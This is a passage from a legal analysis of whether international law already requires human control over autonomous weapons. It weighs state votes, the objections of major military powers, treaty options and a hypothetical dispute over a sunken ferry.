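States agree on a modest version of this duty. Only people can carry out the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, so an army must keep enough human judgment to meet them. In 2019 the parties to the 1980 convention endorsed the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, and the September 2026 report also includes this idea. This modest duty follows from rules that already bind every state, so it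 doesn't need to become a new custom.

Campaigners usually want something stronger, such as a duty to supervise every autonomous weapon or to have a person approve each target. Some practice supports a duty to supervise, since almost all the autonomous weapons that armies acknowledge have a human operator watching. But armies have their own reason to supervise them, because an unsupervised weapon might shoot down a friendly aircraft. As in the Lotus case, restraint alone does not prove that states believe the law requires it.

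The evidence of acceptance is mixed at best. The votes in New York show broad concern, but when states ask for new rules, they weaken the argument that those rules already exist. The United States and Russia removed the review of AI-selected targets from the Geneva text, which is direct evidence that they do not accept a duty to carry out such reviews. Russia also insisted that each state choose its own form of control, which makes it hard to believe that the two countries disliked only the wording.

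A few objectors can't always prevent a rule from forming, but the states objecting to a rule on autonomous weapons are among those with the most advanced weapons. The closest comparison is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges noted that many states had voted against the General Assembly resolutions condemning those weapons or had abstained. The votes on autonomous weapons are much less divided, with only five states opposed in 2025. But the five included the United States, Russia and Israel, so supporters of a duty still lack the representative practice that custom requires. Even if a duty formed, these states could try to escape it as persistent objectors.

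Supporters could write a treaty without them. Løvold concludes that states serious about limits on AI weapons must now work outside the 1980 convention. States agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in this way in 1997, after many armies had used them for decades, so long use of a weapon doesn't stop states from prohibiting it. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members long before it created a duty for other states.

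The best evidence for a customary duty would come from a dispute about a real attack. Suppose one of Norland's boats sank a ferry, and several governments protested that Norland had broken international law by letting the boat fire without human approval. If Norland answered that an officer had approved the shot, it would be accepting the rule and disputing only the facts. If it answered that the law requires no such approval, and few governments disagreed, it would be hard to argue that the duty exists. Military manuals would also be evidence if they described human approval as a legal requirement, which is why the new American directive is worth watching.

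The next two years of talks could also produce evidence of customary law, even if the opponents of a treaty don't intend it. During the November conference, the draft was changed to suggest that a new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only where necessary. That wording suits states that want no new obligations, but it could also help the text become custom. The core articles of the continental shelf convention gained authority as custom because states had seen them as existing or emerging law. If the parties adopt a text on human control in 2028 and declare that it only restates the law, Russia and the United States will find it harder to argue later that the law never required such control.
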